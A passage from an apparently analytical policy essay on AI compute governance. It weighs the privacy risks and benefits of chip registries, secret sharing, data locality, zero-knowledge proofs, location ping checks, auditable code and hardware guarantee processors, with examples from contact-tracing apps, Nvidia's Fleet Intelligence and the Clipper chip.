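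Adding a sixth or seventh holder would therefore help less than making the existing five less alike. They could use different software, come under different legal systems and belong to rival alliances. They could also replace all the shares every few months, which would make stolen shares useless unless the thief had collected enough of them between two replacements.

### Collusion and refusal

Even without an intruder, the holders could choose to pool their shares. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) suggests that banks and hospitals could split their data among several large cloud companies, and argues that collusion is unlikely because these companies are rich and have an economic motive to stay honest. That argument is plausible for commercial fraud but much less reassuring for government access, because the largest American cloud companies are all subject to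 the US government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. It could send similar orders to several companies at once, even if they would never conspire with each other.

Rival governments would make better holders. If the United States and China each held shares of the registry, and every query needed both governments' consent, neither could search it alone for the other's laboratories or its own dissidents. They might still cooperate against a third party that both disliked. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar arrangement for the security hardware on AI chips. Two hostile blocs would each design a processor, every output would have to pass through both, and the device would lock if the outputs disagreed. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device as long as the two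 blocs did not collude.

Dividing the registry allows holders to block a query by refusing to take part. If each of five holders has a 5 per cent chance of being unwilling or unable to cooperate when an inspector asks, a query that needs all five will fail 23 per cent of the time, while one that needs any three will fail about once in a thousand attempts. Refusals would also tend to come when inspection mattered most, since a government that was breaking the rules would have the strongest reason to withhold its share. A threshold of three out of five is a reasonable compromise, provided that no alliance controls three of the holders.

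### When searching becomes too easy

Federation can also fail even if no holder is captured, if queries become so quick and broad that users hardly notice the divisions. European police data are moving this way. European states keep their own DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records but let each other's police search them automatically, under arrangements that began with a treaty signed at Prüm, Germany, in 2005. A 2024 EU regulation, known as Prüm II, adds facial images and provides for a central router that can send one biometric search to many national databases at once. The router does not store the databases, but it lets an officer search them almost as if they were one.

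Supporters can answer that a fingerprint search first returns only a match and a reference number, and that the person's details follow in a separate step. This limits casual browsing, but governments can relax the query rules that set these steps without moving any data.

Something similar happened within Estonia. Banks there keep their own customers' statements, but several agencies could request them through one government system, the enforcement register. According to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026), an inspection found that the Financial Intelligence Unit had used the register to obtain people's bank statements without an adequate legal basis, and the justice minister suspended the unit's access in the summer of 2025. Keeping the statements at separate banks did not prevent this, because agencies could request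 them all through one system. But that system also let the minister stop the unit's requests in one place.

The suspension lasted more than a year and made the unit's work harder. Its head complained that if criminals moved money stolen in Finland to an Estonian account, his staff could not tell the Finns where it had gone (Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026)). Compute inspectors would face the same difficulty, because when work is divided among several providers, none of them can see it. A federation that made every cross-border query slow and difficult would miss some of the violations it was built to find.

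It could avoid much of this by treating two kinds of query differently. The joint sum could run automatically every quarter for every numbered customer and return only the identifiers of those above a fixed threshold. Queries about a named customer, which reveal much more, could be limited. If each agency could make at most fifty of these a month to each register, it would need almost seventeen years to copy a register of 10,000 customers.

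## Data locality: keeping records where they are made

In a federation with query limits, each member still holds a register that its own staff can search. Data locality removes that register by leaving the records with the chip owner or cloud provider that produced them. An inspector sends a question and receives only the answer, ideally a yes or no on whether the owner followed a rule.

The party holding the records is also the party under inspection, so an inspector who can't see the records needs some other reason to believe its answers. Most of the techniques below are meant to provide one.

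### Logs that the owner keeps

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short value that commits the owner to a record without revealing it. The owner feeds the record and a long random number into a hash function, hands over the resulting code, and keeps the record. If an inspector later asks for the record, the owner provides it with the random number, and the inspector runs the function again to check that the codes match. Changing a single digit of the record would produce a different code. The random number stops anyone from guessing the record by trying likely values.

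Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early and influential design for AI chips. While a model is training, its weights (the numbers it learns) are spread across the memory of many chips. In this scheme, each chip's firmware interrupts the work at random moments, on average once every ten days in the worked examples, and copies the weights in that chip's memory. The copy stays on the owner's disks. Only its hash is recorded, either in a part of the chip that the owner can't rewrite or on a server that the inspector trusts. The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and gives the inspector hashes of it.

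An inspection would then go like this:

1. The inspector picks chips at random from a list of all the owner's chips, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
2. For each hash, the owner identifies the training run that produced it.
3. The owner loads that run's transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the transcript against the hashes the owner reported earlier, then repeats a few short stretches of training to see whether each saved version of the model really leads to the next.
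4. The cluster tests the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on total operations, and reports pass or fail.

Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable for large runs. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 operations, a run at the limit would occupy about 3,800 chips for thirty days at full rated speed, and about 95 per cent of those chips would save at least one snapshot. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence, and inspecting about 63 chips a month gives a 90 per cent chance of finding some. Shavit puts the yearly total at 771. For a limit the size of the training run behind GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, the total rises to 24,300, almost a quarter of the fleet. These figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half shows a model that was still allowed.

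This is much better for privacy than a central Level 4 registry, since the inspector never sees the data, the settings or the model. But a single snapshot doesn't show how large a run was, so the owner has to keep transcripts of small runs too. Data locality can replace a central record of workloads, but the scheme still needs a central international directory of who owns each chip, or the inspector would have nothing to sample from.

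Shavit left two problems open. Nobody had a provably secure way to detect a fake transcript, and researchers had already defeated the early methods. The firmware also could not reliably distinguish model training from climate simulation, so some chips would have had to stay outside the system.

### Watching the cables

Later designs depend less on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Only one uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, either taps on network cables or sensors that measure things like power, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Engineers could add some of the external devices to chips already in use, including chips that are too insecure to log their own work. Baker and colleagues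 expect that a determined state could evade all the technical methods until much more research is done.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the cable version in detail. Every connection between a data centre and the outside world passes through a device that hashes the traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes and challenges the owner to produce the original data inside a sealed facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^3200), however much traffic there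 had been. Nobody has built the whole device, though most of its parts are on sale.

The design protects the data centre's secrets better than its customers'. Cankaya and colleagues have in mind sites that run language models for outside customers. The owner would have to store everything the device hashed, including users' questions and the model's replies, for as long as the agreement required. The inspector would see only hashes, but a chatbot company that now deletes conversations after a month might have to keep them for a year, where its own employees, hackers and the local police could get at them.

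### Proving a fact without showing the record

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have less than one chance in a million of guessing right twenty times in a row. The friend ends up convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

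A cloud provider could similarly prove to an inspector that Northgate's total usage is within a limit, without revealing anything else about its bills. Suppose the limit is a million chip-hours and Northgate's bills total 400,000. The provider has committed to each bill, using a type of commitment that anyone can add together to get a commitment to the total. It subtracts the total from the limit and writes the difference, 600,000, as twenty binary digits. It commits to each digit, then proves that each is a zero or a one and that together they make up the difference. Twenty binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, so the difference can't be negative and the total can't be over the limit. An ordinary computer can do all this in less than a second, although checking a customer with several providers would also require secret sharing between the providers.

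Proving what a chip computed takes much more computation, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the current systems. One proves steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, here by training a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a step takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step in its own tests. Checking is much faster, and a laptop can verify that system's final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

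If proving a full training run also took a thousand times as long as the run, a run of 10^24 operations would need about 690 million chip-hours of proving. At the earlier price of $1.44 per chip-hour, a developer would pay about $1 million for the run and about $1 billion for the proof.

The time needed to produce a proof is falling faster for finished models. The zkLLM system needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The fastest system that Xia and colleagues list, which comes from a company, proves the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on a single H100, several times faster than most people read.

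Another way to save money is to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a certificate that doesn't require more computation when training runs longer. For a model with 13 billion weights, it takes about two minutes, but it shows only that the finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chose. It doesn't show how many operations the developer used, so an inspector couldn't use it to enforce a limit on them. Governance plans differ on whether to rely on such techniques. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, of which four include cryptographic proof of training and seven include on-site inspectors.

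### Red light, green light

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem before AI developers did. A warhead's gamma rays can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement would also reveal details of its design. An information barrier is a sealed box containing a detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the measurement with thresholds that both sides have agreed, turns on a green or red light, and keeps no data. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such barriers to check whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a minimum amount. They never put them into routine use.

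One difficulty is building a box that both sides trust. The host worries that it hides a recorder, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light to turn green. A common solution is to make several identical boxes from simple parts, then let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. Britain and Norway built a deliberately simple box in a joint project that began in 2007.

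Shavit's trusted cluster is an information barrier for software. It is much harder to check than a barrier that tests three physical properties with a few basic circuits, because repeating part of a training run takes advanced AI chips that hardly anyone can inspect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests putting the barrier beside each chip instead. A security processor would produce "receipts" of which data the chip had processed and how, then turn them into the general statement that the inspector wanted. If nobody can automate that last step, the fallback is to give the inspector the receipts, which would reveal the details the barrier is meant to hide.

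### Deleting on schedule

Deleting records early limits what someone can seize. In Shavit's examples, inspectors aim to find evidence within thirty days of a run's end, so an owner could delete a transcript soon after it passed inspection. If owners kept transcripts for 90 days instead of five years, someone who captured a data centre would find about a twentieth as much. Owners could keep the commitments on file for longer, because they reveal practically nothing without the records and random numbers used to make them.

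A new government could order owners to stop deleting records, so short retention only protects the privacy of what people did before it took power. Short retention also destroys evidence that an honest inspector might need, for example to check the story of a whistleblower who comes forward after a year. A sensible compromise would be to delete the data and intermediate models quickly but keep a brief summary of each run, such as the total operations and the test result, for several years.

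### Asking a chip where it is

Location checks apply the same principle to Level 1. In a delay-based check, or ping check, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, shows how to convert this time into a maximum distance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

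An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal break this limit. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and can't appear to be nearby. A slow reply proves much less, because it might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection. Location is also harder to verify when countries are close together. Qingdao, in China, is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, so a server in Seoul could rule out Qingdao only if the reply took less than 6 milliseconds.

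The 200,000-kilometre figure is slightly generous to the inspector, because radio signals travel at almost 300,000 kilometres per second. At that speed, the 10-millisecond circle grows to 1,500 kilometres. No signal is fast enough to beat this stricter test, but IAPS suspects that chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail it, perhaps more than half the time, because internet traffic takes detours. In one of its examples, data travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 kilometres apart. If the inspector allows for typical detours, the circles shrink and more of these chips pass, but a smuggler with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

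Results with existing public servers are imprecise. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented cloud chip in which the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. Combined with the other measurements, it still ruled out nine of eleven false locations around the world. A dedicated network with servers near likely smuggling routes should do better. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that such a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware.

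In its 2026 assessment, CSET favoured ping checks. Its researchers required a location check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only ping checks and physical inspections met all four criteria among the methods they reviewed. GPS failed on security, and IAPS notes that someone can fake a GPS signal for about $200. Tavenner reports that CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. Feldgoise nevertheless said that ping checks have serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement.

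A ping check misses any diversion on the way to the data centre, because a chip can't reply until somebody has installed and connected it. And if a smuggler extracted a chip's secret key, a decoy could answer from the approved site while the real chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their test on 24 Nvidia H200s identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one reading, and every time from the better of two. But each reading takes about 2.9 seconds, and every millisecond an owner could cut from that time would hide 100 kilometres of distance.

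For someone worried about surveillance, the imprecision of a ping check is an advantage. The check shows that a particular chip is switched on somewhere inside a large circle, but doesn't identify the building, the user or the workload. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* criticises this limitation, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or might belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The criticism is fair, but an export official would need customer data to tell the two apart, with all the risks of Level 3.

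The check becomes more revealing if the server keeps every reply, because the log would show when each chip was on and roughly when it moved. A chip could avoid this by working out its own position from several servers and reporting only whether it was in a permitted area. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that uses no signals. An official would name a chip by its serial number, and its owner would have a day or two to deliver it to a nearby American embassy. The official would learn little beyond the fact that the chip is still in the country. However, this method depends on a central registry of chips and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald and IAPS also recommend as a safeguard against faked ping checks.

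### Three contact-tracing apps

Covid contact tracing came closest to testing data locality on whole populations. Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020. Phones exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth, and each phone kept a list of its encounters for about three weeks. Users who tested positive sent their list to the health ministry, which could turn the codes back into telephone numbers. Ministers had promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. But on 4 January 2021, when almost 80 per cent of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code. The police had already tried to use it in a murder investigation. The next month, parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

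Luca was a private German app that most of the country's states bought in 2021. Guests scanned a code at a restaurant, and a central server stored an encrypted record of the visit. Nobody could open the record without keys from both the restaurant and the local health office. In November 2021 a man died after falling as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. At their request, the health office asked the restaurant for the data as if a guest had been infected, and the restaurant agreed. German law allowed such data to be used only for infection control, but the police got the details of 21 people, and prosecutors later apologised.

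The German government's own Corona-Warn-App, launched on 16 June 2020, left much less data for the police to request. The government had first favoured a central server, but changed its mind that April after criticism from security researchers. Phones broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes and stored the codes they received for 14 days. An infected user could choose to publish their codes, and everyone else's phone downloaded the list and checked it for matches, so the server never held a record of who had met whom. The app issued warnings until the spring of 2023, and there is no well-known case of the police using it to reconstruct someone's contacts.

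TraceTogether's lists also began on people's phones, so local storage evidently isn't enough if the state can demand the data and decode it. Dividing Luca's keys gave no protection once both holders agreed to help. Three apps are too few to separate the effect of design from that of law and politics, but the two German apps ran in the same country under similar rules, so comparing them is more informative.

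A compute inspector could copy the Corona-Warn-App's short storage period and its lack of a readable central file, but not the anonymity that protected its users. Those users had little reason to lie, since the app's warnings went to them and helped protect their families. A developer breaking a treaty would have a strong reason to lie, because its reports would go to someone with the power to punish it. The inspector must therefore know whose chips each report came from.

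### When the home government wants the records

Data locality leaves records within reach of the government of the country where they are stored, and some governments have insisted on local storage for that reason. Since September 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. A 2016 law also requires telephone and internet companies to store the content of messages for up to six months and give the security services access to it. China's 2017 cybersecurity law has similar rules on local storage. To comply, Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud accounts in February 2018 to a data centre run by a state-backed company, and moved the encryption keys to China too. Until then, the Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get those accounts from Apple.

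The schemes proposed by Shavit and by Cankaya and colleagues would make owners keep transcripts and stored traffic, which would give the local police new material. A defender of data locality can reply that governments can already compel companies on their own territory to hand over records, but this is true only of records the companies already have, such as bills.

Data locality protects mostly against outsiders. It prevents a foreign government, a corrupt official at an international agency or a thief with one stolen password from reading the world's records in one place. It also does much to protect someone who rents a server abroad to criticise their own government, because that government would have to persuade a foreign provider or court to help. It doesn't protect people who rent from a provider at home. An owner could encrypt its transcripts so that opening them needed a key held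 in another country, but a government determined to read them could ban the arrangement.

### False records

An owner can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, and a zero-knowledge proof about an invented bill will still be valid. Physical evidence can be faked too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and replaced them with dummies carrying the correct serial-number stickers. When inspectors came, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

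Every local scheme therefore needs some evidence that the owner doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's count of chips sold, a customer's copy of the bill, a tap on the cables, or attestation of the software that writes the logs. Inspectors can combine such evidence through compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates as feasible within a year. The owner proves what most of the chips were doing, and the inspector works out whether the rest could have supported a forbidden run.

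For example, a thousand H100s can perform about 10^24 operations in 29 days on the usual assumptions. If the owner accounts for 95 per cent of that, up to 5 × 10^22 operations are unexplained. That is well below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, but enough for a run that would need approval. The accounting is harder because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run that an owner reports as 10^25 operations may really have used 1.5 × 10^25, and an inspector who allowed for that much repetition could miss a second run half as large as the first.

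### Many small questions

A yes-or-no answer reveals little, but repeated questions can narrow down a hidden figure, as with Northgate's chip-hours. Repeated location checks can narrow down a chip's position in the same way, because each new server adds a circle and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. An agreement could limit the number of questions, for example to one fixed question per owner per quarter. Four yes-or-no answers a year can distinguish at most sixteen possibilities, whatever the question.

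An information budget doesn't protect a secret that fits in a single bit, such as whether a particular journalist rented chips at a site. The questions can also be about things other than size. Shavit wants a trusted cluster to be able to test, for instance, whether a model's training data contains code for cyberattacks. With a different test program, the same cluster could check for articles from a banned newspaper, and the official who asked would never need to see the data. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing on the exact test programs in advance and lodging a hash of each, so that the cluster runs nothing else. Under a treaty between rivals, each side would have a reason to refuse the other's political questions, but in a purely domestic scheme the government alone might choose the questions, and the owner could do little but answer.

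## Auditable code: letting outsiders check the software

Agreeing on test programs in advance helps only if the machines then run those programs and nothing else. The same is true of software that logs a chip's work, answers a ping or adds up a customer's bills. Code is auditable if outsiders can inspect its source, the text that programmers write, and check that it matches the program running on the machine. Checking the match is the hard part, because anyone can publish a harmless program and run a different one.

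### From source code to running program

Suppose a treaty makes every data centre install a small reporting program that should send the registry only the number of chip-hours used each day. The registry's operator writes the program and secretly wants the customers' names too. Outsiders can catch this only if five safeguards all work.

The first step is to publish the source code. If it stayed secret, outsiders could judge the program only by watching it run, and the operator could write it to send names only when nobody was likely to be watching. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose engine software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators missed this for years, until researchers measured the exhaust on the open road. If the source code is published, outsiders can look for instructions that collect names, though someone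 competent still has to read it.

Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which hardly anyone can read. The operator could therefore publish source code without the names, add them to a private copy, and distribute the program built from that copy. Intruders used a similar method against SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, in an attack discovered in 2020. They left the company's stored source code unchanged and replaced one file while the build server was compiling it. About 18,000 customers installed the resulting update, which carried the company's valid signature.

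Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a program matches its published source code. Programmers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as dates and the order of files, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. If several outsiders' copies match the operator's, the operator has added nothing, unless the compiler is corrupt. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler could plant a back door both in the programs it builds and in new versions of itself, without a trace in any source code. Detecting such a back door requires a second compiler written by someone independent.

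The operator could still send the genuine program to ninety-nine data centres and a special version, also validly signed, to the hundredth, where a newspaper rents its servers. A public log of releases prevents this if machines refuse any version that isn't in it. The log's keeper can add entries but can't change or delete them unnoticed, because the keeper regularly publishes a short hash that depends on every entry so far. Anyone who kept last week's hash can check that this week's log only extends the old one. Observers must also compare hashes with each other, or the keeper could maintain two logs and show the second only to the newspaper's provider. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose forged website certificates.

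Next, a checker has to confirm that a machine is running the logged program. In remote attestation, a protected part of the processor hashes each piece of software as the machine starts. The checker sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The checker then looks up the hashes in the public log. Without this step, a data-centre owner could install a version that under-reports, and the registry's operator could run unpublished software on its own servers. Attestation covers what the machine loaded at startup, so it may not reveal an attacker who exploits a bug an hour later.

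These checks work only if the hardware's attestations are accurate. The manufacturer certifies each chip's key, so a dishonest manufacturer, or a government with power over an honest one, could certify a key kept on an ordinary computer and use it to sign any hash. An owner who extracted a key from a chip could also sign any hash. Examining the source, the builds and the log would not reveal the forgery in either case.

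Apple operates most of this chain for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. It lists every production release of the server software in a public log, and a phone sends its request only to a server that attests to running a listed release. But Apple publishes the source code of only some components and designs the chips itself, so a sceptic still has to trust the company about the unpublished code and the hardware.

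### Confidential computing

Confidential computing combines attestation with isolation, in which the processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory and blocks access by everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. A customer checks the attestation, then sends data that only the attested program can decrypt. Companies have adopted confidential computing mainly to protect valuable models and data on computers they don't control.

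Confidential computing could help or hinder a compute registry, depending on where it is used. On rented chips, it hides the customer's work from the cloud provider, which would still have the billing record but might lose some of the detailed measurements that classifiers need. On the registry's own server, it could protect the people listed. Records would arrive encrypted, and a published program would run only the agreed queries. An administrator who opened the file on Northgate, the company in the earlier example, would find nothing readable. This is a good defence against a curious or bribed employee, but a poor one against an operator who can install a new program that allows more queries.

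### What Nvidia's software collects

In December 2025 Nvidia announced what became Fleet Intelligence, the closest existing thing to a treaty's reporting program. The service is for owners of large numbers of Nvidia chips, who install an agent, a small program that streams measurements from each server to a website Nvidia hosts. Nvidia advertised it for maintenance, such as spotting failing parts and idle chips. The company described the service as optional and said its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

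According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the agent monitors each chip's power, temperature, clock speed, memory, errors and how busy it is. It also monitors the server's processor, disk and network use, its drivers, and its containers (the packages in which data centres run programs). The trade publication Converge Digest reports that the agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings. The documented list contains no customer names, code or training data. But it includes several of the measurements from which Heim and colleagues would infer whether a chip is training a model, so the agent collects some of the data that Level 4 would use.

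Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* also describes an inventory in which owners can view their machines by "compute zone". Together, the owners' inventories are close to a private Level 2 register of part of the world's computing capacity, held on one American company's servers.

How much of this can outsiders check? Nvidia has published the agent's source, and a technical post by Nvidia gives auditability as the reason. A suspicious customer can therefore see what the agent collects. Further along the chain there is less to go on:

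- The installation guide from Nvidia requires a companion package for managing the chips, whose name includes the word "proprietary".
- Nvidia's *Releases* page provides checksums, which show that a download arrived undamaged but not that Nvidia built it from the published source.
- Attestation works only on the Blackwell generation and later. The agent runs on older Hopper chips, such as the H100, without it.

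The larger gap is at the receiving end, where Nvidia runs the service that stores the measurements. Customers can read the agent's code to check what data it sends, but they can't learn from it how long Nvidia keeps the data, who looks at it or which government has asked for a copy. Unless outsiders can check the recipient's server in the same way, limits on what the recipient does with the data depend on contracts and law.

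### From optional to required

Within a year the agent had a new purpose. On 6 November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Customers would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by BIS, the American export-control agency.

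*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Three days later, chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed the technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and committed the company to sharing information with the US government (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

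This is a mild and public case of function creep. The purpose is legitimate, and Nvidia did not have to change the maintenance data the agent already collected in order to make the agent compulsory. No legislature had to vote either, since the requirement came from a supplier's terms of business. A cloud company can refuse, but it would risk its supply of chips that have few substitutes. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) asked Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, whether his firm would adopt the agent. Rudometkin said that if promising to do so helped win approval for exports, "by all means, we're going to do it".

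On 30 November, Nvidia also announced the new post of vice-president for global intelligence, whose team will deal with the American intelligence community. Nvidia did not say that this team would see Fleet Intelligence data, but a data centre in Kuala Lumpur has no technical means of making sure that the team doesn't.

The new requirement makes it easier to believe Representative Bill Foster's account of what Nvidia's staff told him privately about chip tracking. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November, they put nothing in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". This is one politician's memory of private conversations, but Nvidia had already confirmed to Reuters that its software could indicate which country a chip was in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers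 to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location partly from communication delays, as a ping check does.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that adding location would take little technical change because chips already transmit a lot of data about temperature and power. That is a fair engineering point, but it also means that a debate about location overlooks the more revealing data. Someone could learn far more about a laboratory's work from a year of power readings than from knowing which country it is in.

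### Beijing's suspicions and the Clipper chip

Foreign buyers had already worried about hidden tracking. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and over American plans for location tracking. The authorities published no technical evidence of a back door. China also had a commercial reason to discourage buyers, since it wanted them to use Chinese chips.

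Nvidia denied the allegation but could do no more, because letting Chinese engineers compare the H20 with its complete design would have given away its most valuable secrets. Any manufacturer of closed hardware, honest or not, can only deny such a claim. In a post that August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that nobody should build back doors into chips, and cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning.

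In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. Each chip contained its own key. Two government bodies each held one part of a copy of that key, so that police with legal authority could combine the parts and listen to a call. This was secret sharing between two holders that answered to the same government.

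The NSA kept the cipher secret, but the government let five outside cryptographers study it in private. In July 1993 they reported finding no significant weakness. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a device that used the same system and found a flaw in a different part. At the start of a conversation, each chip sent a block of data that identified the key police would need to fetch. The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a random fake had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze could find a fake that passed by trying one after another, which took about 42 minutes. A user could then encrypt conversations with the government's strong cipher without the government being able to decrypt them.

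Few people bought Clipper devices, and the plan had failed by 1996. When the NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, cryptographers found no practical way to break it, so the five reviewers had been right about the part they were asked to examine. But when a system's owner invites the auditors, the owner also decides what they can examine. The flaw Blaze found embarrassed the government, but most of Clipper's opponents objected to the spare keys and would have done so even if the code had been flawless.

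Critics of the Clipper chip could easily buy other encryption, whereas people who distrust Nvidia's chips have few alternatives of similar quality. A closed tracking system might therefore survive much more opposition than Clipper did. It still would not work for a treaty, because a rival state would not trust it.

Publishing a design doesn't always remove suspicion either. Aarne and Petrie cite two published American encryption standards in which people have suspected the NSA of planting weaknesses. Critics of the older one, DES, worried for years about its unexplained tables of numbers, which turned out to strengthen the cipher against an attack not yet publicly known. The other, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates random numbers from two published constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that predicts the output. Outsiders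 could not tell from the constants whether anyone had done so. Aarne and Petrie conclude that rival states would need to justify every design choice to each other, and perhaps design the most sensitive parts together from scratch.

### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes applying this approach to AI chips through a security system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). The AI chip and all its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt or block the data and sign statements about the chip's work. Processors in different enclosures can combine their statements. For example, a thousand of them might certify that a model took fewer than 10^24 operations to train, without giving the exact number.

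If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection circuit erases the secret keys on both chips, so the device can no longer sign anything. An optional version would also blow fuses that ruin the AI chip. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it over a network.

Under the proposal, very different parties could set the rules. If the owner set them, the device would mainly help the owner prove things to others. If a quorum of states set them, the processor would accept a new rule only after enough governments had signed it, for example three out of five. Such a rule might cap the number of operations in a training run, require safety tests during training, or stop large jobs unless the owner holds a current licence.

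All the hardware and software designs would be open, and inspectors would watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. If a manufacturer slipped a thousand altered devices into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). If it altered a single device, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. A spy who wanted to read one laboratory's work might need only one altered device, so the plan also assigns devices to customers at random so that the spy can't choose where it ends up.

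If states don't trust each other enough to share a design, each bloc could build the enclosures that guard the other's chips, since each would want enclosures its rival can't open. Aarne and Petrie think this wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other's chips.

Opponents of surveillance have good reason to dislike the guarantee processor, however open its design. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip, so every device would contain the means for complete Level 4 monitoring, and only the current rules would limit what it reported. Nvidia assures customers that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switch, but a flexHEG could serve as both. Defenders can reply that the alternative is closed firmware from a single company, about which outsiders know much less.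 They can also argue that a device which can prove a fact on the spot removes the need to send records anywhere.

### Chips that the inspector did not make

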